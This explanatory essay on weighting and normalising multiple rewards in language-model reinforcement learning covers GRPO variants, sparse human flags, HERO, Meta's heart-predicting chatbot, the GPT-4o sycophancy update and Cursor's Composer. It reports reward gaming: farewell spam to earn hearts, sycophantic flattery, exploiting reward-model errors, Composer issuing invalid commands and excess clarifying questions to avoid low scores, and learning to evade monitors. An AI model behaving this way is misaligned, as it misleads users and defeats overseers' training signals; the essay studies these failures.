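Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem. The checker gives four of them 1 point and the other four 0. A person flags one of the successful answers with −1, perhaps because it reached the right result by cheating.

If the engineers add the two signals first, the flagged answer totals 0. The group then has three scores of 1 and five of 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The flagged answer's advantage is −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77, the same as for an ordinary failure. The flag cancels the success, but the model can't learn that the person considered this answer worse than a wrong one.

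The engineers could instead normalise each signal separately and add the results. The checker's scores become +1 and −1. Only one of the eight answers has a flag, so the flag signal becomes −2.65 for that answer and +0.38 for each of the others. The flagged answer gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while an ordinary failure gets −1 + 0.38 = −0.62.

A larger flag would also separate the two, but it has side effects.

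| Method | Size of flag | Flagged answer | Ordinary failure | Unflagged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | −1 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Add, then normalise | −2 | −1.89 | −0.38 | +1.13 |
| Add, then normalise | −10 | −2.62 | +0.24 | +0.56 |
| Normalise each, then add | any | −1.65 | −0.62 | +1.38 |

With a flag of −10, ordinary failures have a positive advantage, so training makes wrong answers more likely. With separate normalisation, the size of the flag has no effect, so a designer who has worked out a break-even penalty would have to apply it as a weight after normalising. In this group, any weight above 0.66 puts the flagged answer below the failures.

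### Results with separate normalisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues developed this method at NVIDIA and described it in *GDPO* (2026). After adding the normalised rewards, they rescale the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which would change the numbers in the example but not their order.

In the first experiment, small models were trained to call outside programs, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy when each reward was normalised separately and 30.2% with GRPO. Its format was correct 80.7% of the time with separate normalisation and 76.3% with GRPO. The model never learned the format when GRPO was used without dividing by the standard deviation.

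In a second task, a model was trained to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Before this training, it scored 29.8% on problems from the AIME competition, but over 90% of its answers were too long. Training with separate normalisation shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, to 29.4%, while accuracy fell to 23.1% with GRPO.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that GRPO may optimise one objective to the detriment of the others, so it uses the variance of each reward to balance their influence. But equal influence is also a choice of weights, and people may not want a format rule to count as much as a safety objection. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly argues that separate normalisation still weights the rewards implicitly and leaves conflicts between them unresolved. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors,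 Verma (2026) lists the method among the ideas that failed.

Programs supplied all the rewards in Liu and colleagues' tests and scored every answer. A person's flag would be much rarer. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, calculate how much such a signal can influence a batch. They add up the squares of the advantages that a reward produces, and call the sum its energy. With B prompts and G answers to each, it is

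energy = B × π × (G − 1)

where π is the share of prompts on which the reward differs between answers. If people flag an answer on one prompt in a hundred, and the checker separates the answers on every prompt, the flags have a hundredth of the checker's energy.

Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rarer reward's advantages by the square root of the ratio, up to a cap. In tool calling, their models reached a format score of 0.8 after 14 or 15 training steps, compared with 19 for separate normalisation alone and 34 for GRPO. Their final accuracy was less than a percentage point higher than with separate normalisation.

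The correction could do harm when flags are this rare. Without the cap, the flags would get a weight of 10, and each unflagged answer in the example would gain 3.8 for not having a flag. That gain would outweigh the −1 for failing the check, so training would reinforce the wrong answers in that group. A mistaken flag would also have ten times the effect.

*TRiMS* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, a rare success that counts for too much. When only one answer in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, whereas each of four successes would get 1. Large advantages can make training unstable, so *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. This reduces the advantage of a rare success when success is more common in the rest of the batch, but it would increase the advantage of a rare, separately normalised flag. With one flagged answer among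 a hundred prompts of eight answers each, the flags have a standard deviation of about 0.035 across the batch and 0.33 within the flagged group, so the flag's advantage would become about nine times as large. Strengthening flags makes more sense when the people who give them are rarely wrong.

### Making one reward depend on another

Reward weights may have little effect when one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues' models learned to keep within the length limit long before their accuracy improved. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

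Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalisation, the larger model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but so did the share of overlong answers, from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, apply a similar idea to a checker and a reward model. They tested both on problems whose answers are hard to check. One strict checker accepted only 10% of correct answers, while a better one accepted 68% and no wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones.

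The method, HERO, uses the reward model to rank answers only within the groups the checker forms. For problems that are easy to check, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer stays below every answer the checker accepts, however much the reward model favours it. The table shows the percentage of test problems a model solved after training on 2,000 easily checked problems.

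| Reward in training | Four tests with easily checked answers | One test with answers that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum was hardly better than the checker alone, so the gain came from how HERO combines the signals. Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the correct ones, probably because it gives the model something to learn from when it fails every attempt. When every attempt fails, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would scale up even a reward range of 0.1 to normal size, and the reward model alone would determine which wrong answers to reinforce.

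The reward model worked badly without a checker. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems that are hard to check, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. The language model had learned to produce answers that the reward model overrated.

HERO's reward model had learned mainly from problems with checkable answers, not from people's ratings. HERO shows how to combine a strict signal with a graded one, but a model trained on human ratings would make different mistakes. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses a checker where one exists and a reward model for open-ended prompts, so it doesn't combine the two on the same answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains on both a checker's reward and human demonstrations to keep answers accurate while making them resemble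 what people write.

### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users probably never think of adding one. Users also seldom add a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is right. The team left this bias in the reward model and relied on a separate safety reward to counter it.

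They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

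People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had just written something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

In 100,000 messages, the highest weight produced about 28 more hearts and about 2,080 more messages containing "bye". If those farewells got hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about 2 of the 28. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe, rather than from this easily visible gaming.

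Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would make one reward depend on another, as in the maths experiments.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chatbots that play characters, describes a way to detect this kind of failure. The team compared each new version with the previous one using two reward models, one trained on ordinary users' conversations and the other on internal ones. For version 12, the user-trained model scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, but the internally trained model did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two models, or a new version scoring higher more than 65% of the time, as a warning that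 the chatbot is exploiting a reward model's errors.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious failure of this kind when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

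OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably contributed to the sycophancy.

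OpenAI has not published the weights or the method it used to combine the rewards. But if the combined reward is normalised, adding a new reward can weaken an old one even when the old one's weight stays the same. If two rewards are independent and have the same standard deviation, their sum has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so after normalisation the original reward has 71% of its former influence. A third such reward would reduce it to 58%.

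OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those that decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and a model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure whether or not it has become more useful. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

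OpenAI then promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

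Most of these changes concern the decision to release a model rather than how reward signals are weighted in training. That seems sensible, because a rating given seconds after an answer can't show whether the advice was good. The expert testers also provided a rare human signal, the only one that pointed to the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the frequent, easily counted signal.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

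The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the next edit as a developer types. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

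0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The penalty encourages it to avoid rejection by making no suggestion, which the designers want because bad suggestions are distracting.

The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions has risen by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The model has mainly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected.

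Engineers have to decide what it means when a user doesn't respond. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion experiment in which the software records a rejection if the developer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A developer still reading a long suggestion would count as rejecting it, which could teach the model to prefer short ones.

Cursor's larger model, Composer, can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the project and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

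Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The engineers initially discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Training made ordinary failures less likely but did not penalize these attempts, so they could become more common. Deleting interrupted trips from a robot's data causes the same problem, except that here the model's own commands determined which attempts the engineers deleted. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

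The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. It began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Composer was avoiding situations where it could score badly, like the lander that avoided interventions by staying in the air. More generally, penalising what a monitor catches can teach a model to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour.

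Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model learns from real users, because people trying to finish their work will object. That is plausible for code, where a missing edit is obvious. It was less true of GPT-4o, whose users gave good ratings to its flattery. User feedback seems to be a better safeguard when people can see whether the answer worked.

Human feedback may become rarer relative to automated signals as coding agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets a user's response within an hour, but they expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours or less often. The feedback would then be clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result. Automated tests could still run throughout the task, so coding agents would be more like a robot whose supervisor occasionally steps in.

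A developer can also stop an agent partway through a task. As with the delivery robot, what the agent learns from a stop depends on how the engineers record it. Discarding the unfinished attempt would leave bad work unpenalized, as it did with Composer's broken commands. The engineers could ask the developer for a reason, but developers who interrupt an agent may be too busy to answer.
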